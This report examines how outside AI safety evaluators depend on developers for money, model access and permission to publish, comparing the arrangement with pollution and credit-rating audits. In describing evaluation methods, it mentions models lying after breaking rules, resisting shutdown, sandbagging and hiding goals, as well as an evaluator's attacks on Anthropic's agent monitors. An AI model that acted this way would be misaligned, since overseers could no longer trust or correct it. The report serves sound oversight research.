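# How third-party AI safety evaluators depend on developers for funding and access

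## Outside evaluators and what they need from developers

An external safety evaluation is a test of an AI model, or a review of its developer's safety claims, by an outside organisation. Developers are the companies that make the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The outside organisation may be a private third-party evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, or a government institute that tests advanced models. Much of the work takes place shortly before a release, when the developer grants pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model the public cannot yet use. The developer then usually reports some of the results in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

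Outside evaluators rarely have a copy of the model they test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the typical outside evaluation as a test of checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Evaluators reach these through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the developer's servers and receive the answers. They write tasks, run them, score the results and judge what the scores imply about possible harm. In early tests, evaluators asked a chatbot a question and graded the reply. As OpenAI observed in May 2026, models now use tools and keep track of information over many steps, so evaluators often have to supply a working computer environment as well as a question.

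### What the tests look for

Many of the tests measure a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into a network, or carrying out long projects on its own. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst behaviour an evaluator observes is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. So evaluators put effort into elicitation, which means prompting a model, giving it tools or training it so that a test shows its full ability. This is much easier with a helpful-only model, a version that the developer has trained to answer any request, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

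Other tests examine what a model tends to do. An evaluator looking for deception might give the model a goal, put a rule in its way, and see whether it breaks the rule and then lies about it. The chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, sometimes shows whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie, but developers often hide it from ordinary users. Evaluators also check whether a model accepts correction and shutdown. Brundage and colleagues distinguish passive loss of control, in which people cannot monitor or correct a system, from active loss of control, in which the system resists their oversight. To test for active resistance, an evaluator can tell a model to stop halfway through a task and record whether it complies or interferes with the means of stopping it.

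Unlike tests of ability, tests of safeguards need the refusals, filters and account monitoring all in place, because the evaluator is trying to get around them. Special privileges undermine tests of account monitoring, since a developer that exempts the evaluator learns little about whether it would catch an ordinary attacker.

### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers have most of the practical advantages in evaluating their own models. They know how they trained the model, and outside evaluators generally have a fraction of their computing, staff and specialised tools. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside evaluation because developers have two weaknesses that more resources would not fix. A team may fail to foresee how its own system could go wrong, and cohesive groups tend to dismiss their own doubts. OpenAI concedes a version of this point when it describes outside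 assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". Incentives are another problem, because the company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release also bears the commercial cost of delay. This can put pressure on its safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early.

There is some evidence that outside evaluators find problems. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-deployment tests by the British and American government institutes exposed safety problems that developers then fixed before release. The American institute has also searched ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its user, for new security vulnerabilities, which OpenAI describes as a preliminary step. In March 2026, METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.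 These cases show that outsiders can find what insiders missed, but not how often they do, since the parties chose to make these cases public.

An outsider can also be useful without running new tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes two kinds of assessment. Confirmatory assessments review the developer's own work to see whether its conclusions hold up, so they depend heavily on the developer's records. Robustness assessments examine the same safety claims by other methods and depend heavily on access to the model.

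### The main evaluators

Few organisations do this work. At the end of 2025, by the estimate of Brundage and colleagues, the specialised non-profits and government institutes had perhaps a few hundred full-time employees working on the most advanced models. The main ones are:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.
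- Apollo Research, an organisation of about 15 to 20 people that concentrates on deception.
- SecureBio, which assesses biological risks.
- Irregular, a private security company that tests models' hacking skills.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its American counterpart, which has substantially fewer resources.

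### Access, money and permission to publish

Developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. This holds whether the developer commissions an evaluation or merely agrees to one.

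Evaluators cannot test a model before deployment unless its developer gives them access, and developers commit to little in their safety policies. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy provides for evaluation by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same phrase, and OpenAI's commits it to working with third parties "when available and feasible". The level of access also varies. Most evaluators get black-box access, meaning that they send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its chain of thought. White-box access extends to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Evaluators must ask separately for documents, logs, training data and helpful-only versions of the model. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company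 with access close to an employee's.

The need for access also puts pressure on evaluators, even if nothing in their contracts does. An evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and may avoid findings that would put the relationship at risk.

Second, evaluators depend on developers for money or computing. Some receive payment from the developers they assess. Others refuse payment but accept free use of the models, which is valuable because an evaluator may have to run a long task many times to get a reliable score. For example, METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. If a developer withdrew the free tokens, METR would have to pay for the same tests or run fewer of them.

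Evaluators may also need the developer's permission to publish. To see an unreleased model, an evaluator commonly signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids it to reveal what it learns except as the developer allows. The NDA may also give the developer publication approval, the right to review the evaluator's report and block its release. Brundage and colleagues found that the parties almost always negotiate these contracts individually and keep them confidential. As a result, readers of a favourable report usually cannot tell whether the evaluator was free to publish an unfavourable one.

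### Evaluations and audits

Press reports and company announcements use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, but the difference affects how much a reader should infer. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming that a particular claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. If an evaluator finds that a model fails nine out of ten hacking tasks, that evaluation doesn't assure anyone that the developer will release the same version, or that the developer's account of its safeguards is true.

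In early 2023, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the first well-known pre-deployment tests, on GPT-4 for OpenAI and Claude for Anthropic. The team later became METR. According to OpenAI's system card, ARC worked with several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). It also did not have the version that OpenAI later released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, improvements that were relevant to the abilities ARC was testing. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the risks.

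Many people took METR for an auditor, and in 2024 it published a statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, to correct them. METR wrote that it should not be regarded as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations and had provided no meaningful oversight. The work was done under NDA, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to share its findings with anyone outside the developers. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect the decision to release. The statement is credible because an organisation has little to gain from playing down its own best-known work.

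Brundage and colleagues place METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first exercises to reach the lowest of their four levels of audit. The paper's many co-authors include METR employees, so the field is partly describing its own work. Even so, Brundage and colleagues call that lowest level the peak of current practice and think the top two are not yet feasible.

### How much of the testing comes from outside

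*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examines 75 public system cards for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It traces every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it maps, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside organisations, or a little over two per card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A small set of funders supports much of the work.

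The map contains only what evaluators and funders disclose, and the gaps are probably not random. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party tests without naming the testers, and nobody can trace the funders of an anonymous evaluator. Outside tests that never reach a system card are missing altogether, so the true share of outside work could be higher than 32%. Undisclosed payments would make developers' funding of evaluators look rarer than it is. The 32% also isn't weighted by effort, so a benchmark that runs in an afternoon counts as much as a three-week investigation.

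### A test of independence

A useful test of an evaluator's independence is whether it could reach and publish a finding unwelcome to the developer without losing its income, its access or its right to speak. This test is more useful than checking whether the evaluator is called "third-party" or takes no fee, because an evaluator can meet either condition without being independent.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, arrived at similar conditions by studying twelve African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by government institutes. They look at whether evaluators can choose what to test without a provider's approval, publish without restriction, continue their work from one model to the next, and test adversarially without risking their access. They also require that an evaluator be able to run and repeat its tests, which is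 sensible because an organisation that is free to speak may still have too little equipment to find anything. Their distinction between types of resources helps with cases like METR's free tokens. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but credits from a provider as only partly so, because the provider can take them back.

The limits on evaluators' right to speak are enough for the 2023 pilots to fail the test. A publicly funded government institute has a secure income but may still need the developer's consent to see an unreleased model. Some evaluations clearly pass, but mostly where the developer cannot withhold access to the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and 12 of them came from partnerships with developers. The other three, done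 without company involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

An evaluator that fails the test had something to lose, but it may not have shaded its findings, and outsiders seldom learn whether it did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusual in disclosing how such pressure affected it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the study and had no right to approve the public report as a whole. But METR wrote that its need for strong working relationships with companies had influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It avoided inviting prominent comparisons between the companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its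 conclusions, and the omissions it describes sound minor. Still, the wish to work with the same four companies again affected what it wrote, even though it had kept its right to publish and taken no company's money.

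## Paying for an evaluation

Outside evaluators spend money mainly on people and computing. In an appeal to donors, METR said it must hire researchers who might otherwise work at the developers, and that rising pay at AI companies makes this harder. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Because developers bid for the same researchers, they raise the cost of evaluation even when they pay none of it.

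Nobody has settled who should pay for evaluations, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges. Evaluators currently rely on some mixture of fees, free computing, donations and government money, and several people have proposed a common fund or a compulsory levy on developers.

### Fees from the developer

In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires the evaluator. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all of its outside assessors compensation, through direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both. It states that no payment depends on the results, and that some assessors decline the money because of their organisation's philosophy. It doesn't give the amounts or name the assessors who decline.

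Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as their counterparts in older industries do. Apollo generally asks clients for the market value of its work, but refuses any fee that depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. The ban on separate grants is sensible because a general grant could be a reward for almost anything, whereas a reader can compare a market fee with the work done for it.

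The main advantage of fees is that funding grows with the amount of testing. A developer that releases twice as many models pays for twice as many evaluations, and the evaluator doesn't have to find a new donor each time. Fees also mean that the company that profits from the product pays to have it checked.

The conflict of interest comes from repeat business. OpenAI's rule protects the fee for the current evaluation but not future contracts. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that an assessor may come to rely on regular work from a single company. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an evaluator that loses one client may lose a large part of its market. This can affect an evaluation long before anyone writes a conclusion. A paid evaluator may agree to a narrower question, stop looking for failures a little sooner,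 or choose the milder of two accurate wordings.

Readers can look for whether the developer paid for the evaluation and how much of the evaluator's yearly income came from that developer. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI, promises in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* to say when it was paid for an evaluation, require the developer to say so too, and publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. It had not yet carried out a paid evaluation when it last updated the policy.

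### Free computing

METR refuses company money but accepts free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In an earlier appeal to donors, METR said that several developers gave it free access even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. Free tokens can therefore support much of an evaluator's daily work, including writing its software.

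OpenAI counts credits for using its models as compensation. By that definition, an evaluator that accepts free credits has accepted payment in kind, even if it has turned down a fee. In its appeal to donors, METR listed free model access among its "conflicting incentives".

The case for free tokens is that they cost the developer less than their list price and let the evaluator design a test around what it needs to know rather than what it can afford. The evaluator also can't pay salaries or rent with tokens, so it could keep its staff if the developer stopped providing them.

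A smaller token budget would make an evaluator's measurements less precise. Suppose an evaluator runs a model on a task 100 independent times and the model succeeds in about half of them. The standard error of the estimated success rate, which measures the likely error from chance, is 5 percentage points. If the developer cut the token budget by three-quarters, the evaluator could make only 25 attempts, and the standard error would double to 10 points.

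If a developer withdrew free tokens, the model's score could also fall, because elicitation uses up tokens before the final test and models often do better with more time or more attempts. The developer could then get a more reassuring result because the evaluator had fewer tokens. The evaluator could buy replacement tokens for a released model at the public price, but an unreleased model has no public price, so funding from other sources would not solve the problem.

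METR does not publish the value of the free tokens it receives from developers. It would help readers judge its dependence if it gave their dollar value at list price and said whether the developer can stop the supply partway through a study. A fixed allowance that the developer grants in advance and cannot revoke would be safer than one it renews at will.

### Donations

METR depends mainly on donations. Its largest publicised award came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED that brings donors together to fund large projects. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals. METR says independent funding lets it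 pursue the research it considers most promising. A client would be less likely to pay for work that applies to the whole industry.

METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. If the rule didn't cover directed donations, an employee could still give indirectly by recommending a gift through a charitable fund. METR was less strict in an earlier appeal, when it was open to gifts from developers' employees as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

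Transluce accepts gifts from employees of AI developers, which METR now refuses. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, 6% from those of OpenAI employees, and none from the companies themselves. These gifts were all unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control or rule out an area of research.

Accepting these donations is reasonably defensible, since employees who give to an outside evaluator may well want tougher scrutiny of their employer, and a company can't easily cancel its employees' private gifts. But employees of AI companies often hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. If they give more when the shares rise, the evaluator's income depends partly on the company's valuation. A damaging report could then reduce future donations without anyone at the company deciding to punish the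 evaluator. Transluce's figures can't show whether this happens, but they do show how much money is at stake, which most evaluators' disclosures don't.

Philanthropy can also make an evaluator depend on a donor instead of a client. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds tests of models, publishes unusually detailed information about its funding. Its *Funders* lists about $50 million in gifts with stated amounts since June 2022, about 96% of it from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. The list leaves out gifts below $70,000 and income from clients, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's total income is lower. Even so, that donor would be hard to replace.

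The problem extends beyond Epoch AI. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* compared the actual pattern of philanthropic, corporate and government funding with chance allocation, which would produce some overlap among large funders in such a small field, and found significantly more concentration. Evaluators who look like separate checks on one another may therefore share a funder, and a change of mind at one foundation could weaken several of them at once. The finding doesn't establish that the funders influenced any result.

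### Investors, staff and other business

Some of the donors also have investments in the developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that assess those companies. On this view, passing the money through a non-profit does not remove the conflict of interest.

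Some of Epoch AI's funding comes from people who invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main funders of Coefficient Giving, invested in the same round. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some such investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This would stop the donor from profiting personally, but the charity's budget would still depend on the share price if it kept the shares.

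These connections are real, but Bak-Coleman does not show that a donor's investment altered an evaluator's findings. For that to happen, the donor would have to care how a report affected the investment, and the evaluator would have to expect a smaller grant if it published something damaging. Many of these donors fund AI safety because they think the technology is dangerous, so they might welcome or even prefer an alarming report. The connections are a good reason for disclosure and for a wider range of donors, but they aren't evidence that a particular evaluation is wrong.

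The evaluator Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. It expects these stocks to do well in the circumstances where its work matters most, so it will have more money when it needs it. This is a sensible hedge, but it gives an organisation that measures AI progress a financial interest in that progress.

Staff who move from developers to evaluators can bring personal conflicts of interest. Evaluators need people who understand how developers work, and many such people have worked for one. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, previously worked at OpenAI and wrote that she had sold all her equity in the company to reduce any real or perceived conflict. The agreement she signed on leaving also included a non-disparagement clause, although she later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. An obligation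 not to criticise a former employer is harder to get rid of than shares, and readers may never learn of it.

A future job may be a stronger influence than a past one. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) cites METR's own disclosures, which show that one evaluator on its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. The published checklist still had "No" marked for conflicts from employment, because the question covered only people working for both organisations at the same time. Bak-Coleman also identifies a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to its 2026 report on four companies, including OpenAI.

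METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a better test than the checklist. METR asks staff to write down the full details of a possible conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. By this standard, an evaluator in job talks with a company should probably not work on assessing that company at all. METR did disclose the talks, so readers could at least give the work less weight.

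An evaluator may also have ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, in April 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Under the definition in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator must hold no equity in the company it assesses and not depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire could meet that definition when assessing OpenAI even if Anthropic owned part of Goodfire. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still has the stake or has any control over Goodfire. If the stake did influence Goodfire, Goodfire would more likely be too harsh on OpenAI than too lenient.

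The oldest of these problems is that evaluators sell other services to developers. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models, for OpenAI, and later audited its data for the company. It has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch AI says that it asks for full editorial independence over what it publishes, charges at least as much as industry consultants and spends any profit on its mission. These terms are sensible, but an evaluator with several contracts still risks losing more than the fee for one report if that report is unfavorable.

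Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which prohibits auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit. Companies still pay for their own audits, so Congress evidently considered the sale of other services the more urgent problem. AI evaluation has no comparable general prohibition.

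### Government money

Governments can give evaluators a source of income other than developers and donors. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. Epoch AI has also done paid work for the European AI Office and the UK government's technology department.

The economic argument for public funding is that published evaluations benefit people who never pay for them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) compares tests of advanced AI to other scientific measurement that governments support, such as the work of the US standards agency. It proposes public institutes that would produce and maintain the tests, publish their methods and hire highly skilled staff at competitive pay. It also argues that the law should protect these institutes from the developers whose systems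 they evaluate.

Government funding reduces an evaluator's financial dependence on developers but can expose it to political pressure. A government may want to attract AI companies, buy their products or beat other countries to a new technology, and it can redirect a grant when its priorities change. The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025. Ministers can cut a budget more easily than they can change a law, so an evaluator with a one-year grant may be cautious about embarrassing them. Longer grants that officials can't cancel over an unwelcome finding would help. An evaluation warrants more scepticism when the government that pays for it is also promoting the model or the company.

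### A common fund or a levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite for the leading companies, $19 billion to $100 billion, each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. That would cover two to ten lines of work of the size METR described.

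An independent non-profit would administer the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Philanthropists could also contribute. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. Assessors would need a record of competent testing and good security, and would rotate away from a company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

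The argument for pooled or government funding is that a developer could no longer reward or punish an evaluator through its fee. Anthropic accepts at least part of this argument. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

But developers would still have leverage as a group. They might all prefer quick, undemanding assessors, and a voluntary contributor can leave if the fund's choices become inconvenient. If the industry's own body started the fund, developers would have even more leverage unless they gave up control early. The most useful details to check would be who appoints the fund's board, whether contributors can veto an assessor, and how long they must keep paying after a dispute.

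Koivula and Tlaie take encouragement from Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The precedent shows that an industry can organise its own inspections. However, the boiler owners had a strong reason to want honest inspectors, because an explosion would destroy their own property and the association insuring them would share the loss. Much of the harm from an AI model could instead fall on people outside the company. Koivula and Tlaie partly recognise this and argue that liability laws and insurance would eventually have to strengthen developers' incentives.

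A levy would make the contributions compulsory, so a developer could not stop paying after a critical report. No country has such a levy for evaluations of frontier models, but other industries have similar fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires US public companies to pay a fee to support the board that oversees their auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992.

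A drug company can't withhold its fee from an individual reviewer, but the industry still has some influence over the conditions under which reviewers work. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it will review applications. An AI levy would be safer if it were permanent, or if developers had no special role in negotiating its renewal.

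### The trial in Gujarat

Pollution auditing provides better evidence on these remedies than any yet available in AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high potential for pollution had to submit yearly reports by private environmental auditors. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 plants in their sample to the new system, while the rest continued as before.

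The new system made several changes at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy the regulator.

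Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported much more truthfully under the new one than when the plant chose and paid them, which suggests that their incentives mattered more than their skill or character.

In response, the plants cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. The average change was modest, but the plants with the highest emissions made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its severest penalties for extreme violations, so these plants risked the heaviest penalties from an honest report.

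The trial shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because no group of plants received only random assignment, only central payment or only repeat measurements. Random assignment stopped plants from shopping for a lenient auditor, central payment stopped them from withholding the fee, and repeat measurements meant that an auditor who invented a number might get caught. Any one of these could have produced most of the improvement, or they might have worked only in combination.

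The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so the first and second years can be compared. But by the second year the auditors had also had more time to learn that the checks were real, which makes this comparison weaker evidence than the main experiment. The Gujarat experiment doesn't prove that central payment by itself makes evaluators honest, which limits its support for a pooled fund for AI evaluations.

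### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid for these ratings until around 1970, when the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. One common explanation is that cheap photocopying had let investors share ratings without paying. AI evaluations have the same difficulty, because few readers have any reason to buy a report once it is public.

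Credit rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times. Moody's started charging corporate issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, but rose to the same level after it started charging issuers. The increase occurred only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the agency could expect higher fees or because the bonds were of lower quality.

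This was not a randomised trial, so some other change at S&P in 1974 could explain the increase. But using Moody's as a benchmark rules out changes in the bonds as the cause, and the increase appeared where a conflict of interest would be expected to produce one. The comparison also isolates the effect of who pays better than the Gujarat trial. It is reasonable to conclude that being paid by the party under assessment can make an agency's verdict more favourable, even when the agency has a long-standing reputation to protect.

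The consequences were much larger in the 2000s, when agencies rated securities that banks had assembled from mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad models of the housing market and an exceptional fall in house prices also contributed, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of fees alone. But a few banks gave the agencies much of this business and could take it to a competitor. AI evaluators are in a similar position because their potential clients are a few large developers.

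The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to rate new securities of this kind, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. Although the measure had a good rationale and a recent disaster in its favour, Congress replaced it in the final law with a requirement for a study, and the regulator never created the board. Issuers continued to choose and pay the agencies.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

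Random assignment works best when many auditors can do the same job. AI evaluation has few auditors, and they specialise. A lottery that sent SecureBio's biorisk specialists to investigate whether a model deceives its users would waste their expertise. If only two organisations can do a particular test, a lottery between them would still pair the same developers and evaluators repeatedly. The specialised organisations that Brundage and colleagues found were all in the United States or the United Kingdom. The shortage of evaluators also limits rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie recommend.

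Repeating a measurement to check it is also harder in AI evaluation. A technician in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, measure the same pollutant and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure most kinds of dangerous ability. Two honest teams may get different scores because one gave the model better tools or let it work longer. It would be hard to pay evaluators a bonus for accuracy, because there is often no correct answer to compare their results with.

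A second team could partly check an evaluation by rerunning a random sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and token budget. This would catch invented results, faulty scoring and unusually lucky runs, but it would miss easy tests and elicitation that ended too early. These are the more likely effects of wanting to please a developer. To detect them, the second team would have to design its own tests and try to get a higher score from the model.

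The Gujarat plants also had a legal duty to undergo the audits. Without such a duty, a developer could refuse model access even to an excellent evaluator that a pooled fund had chosen and paid in full. Changing who pays would end the evaluator's financial dependence on the developer, but the evaluator would still have to negotiate for access, as METR does now.

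## Agreeing on access with a developer

A private evaluator gets to an unreleased model through a series of agreements, and the developer can refuse at any stage.

### From invitation to delivery

Negotiations over access begin when a developer invites an evaluator or an evaluator asks for access. Either side can decline, and a developer can also ignore a request. The outside tests in a system card therefore come only from evaluators the developer was willing to give access to, and the public rarely hears about requests that fail.

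The evaluator then signs an NDA. In the contract extracts OpenAI has published, the terms of the agreement are confidential, so an assessor needs permission to tell the public what it agreed to. An evaluator that refuses to sign won't receive the non-public information it needs.

The two sides also agree on what the evaluator will test and on which version of the model. By default, OpenAI offers models that are ready or nearly ready for public release, and it gives deeper access when it considers this necessary for the evaluation. An evaluator that finds the offer inadequate can withdraw, but the developer can then release the model without outside testing or find a less demanding evaluator.

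Developers expect evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive access before it is granted, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's answers. It also has new staff practise handling awkward questions, and holds a certificate for the design of its security controls. The developer judges whether such measures are good enough, which gives it another chance to refuse access. A small or new evaluator may not be able to afford these measures.

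Finally, the developer issues credentials for an API and keeps the model on its own servers, so it can stop the evaluator from continuing. OpenAI's published extracts cover confidentiality and publication, but not when the company may withdraw access. If a developer withdrew access halfway through a study, the evaluator would have only the results it had already collected.

### What each grade of access can answer

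An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can test what the public can get from the finished product, with its filters and refusals working, but can't learn much about the underlying model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide a model's full ability, and that usage limits may leave too few runs for reliable statistics.

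A version with fewer safeguards lets an evaluator test whether the model could help someone who got past its refusals make a weapon. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and asked them to work through their own biological scenarios. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

A model's chain of thought can show whether it did badly on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI has shown the chain of thought to several outside organisations for this reason. However, a model can act on a motive that it never writes down, so a chain of thought with no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence than one that reveals it.

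Evaluators fine-tune a model to estimate how dangerous it could become if someone retrained it. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune or download, but the work can be too expensive for outsiders. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. It then asked outside assessors to review the method rather than repeat the experiment. OpenAI changed the fine-tuning in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The assessors could improve the method, but they depended on OpenAI to carry it out.

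Evaluators may also ask for log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next piece of text. These help measure very rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator would need to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly.

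Earlier checkpoints can show when in training a behaviour appeared, and whether later training removed it or only made it harder to see. To look for a goal that never shows in a model's answers, an evaluator may need access to the model's internals, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team with only an API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the exercise doesn't show which of them mattered. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full access to the internals of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

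Evaluators need company documents and staff to check a developer's account of its own conduct. For example, they can't tell from the model alone whether AI is speeding up the company's research, because that also depends on how employees work. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic supplied a draft internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Much of the evidence was non-public, including Anthropic's monitoring for signs of acceleration.

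### The Access Levels

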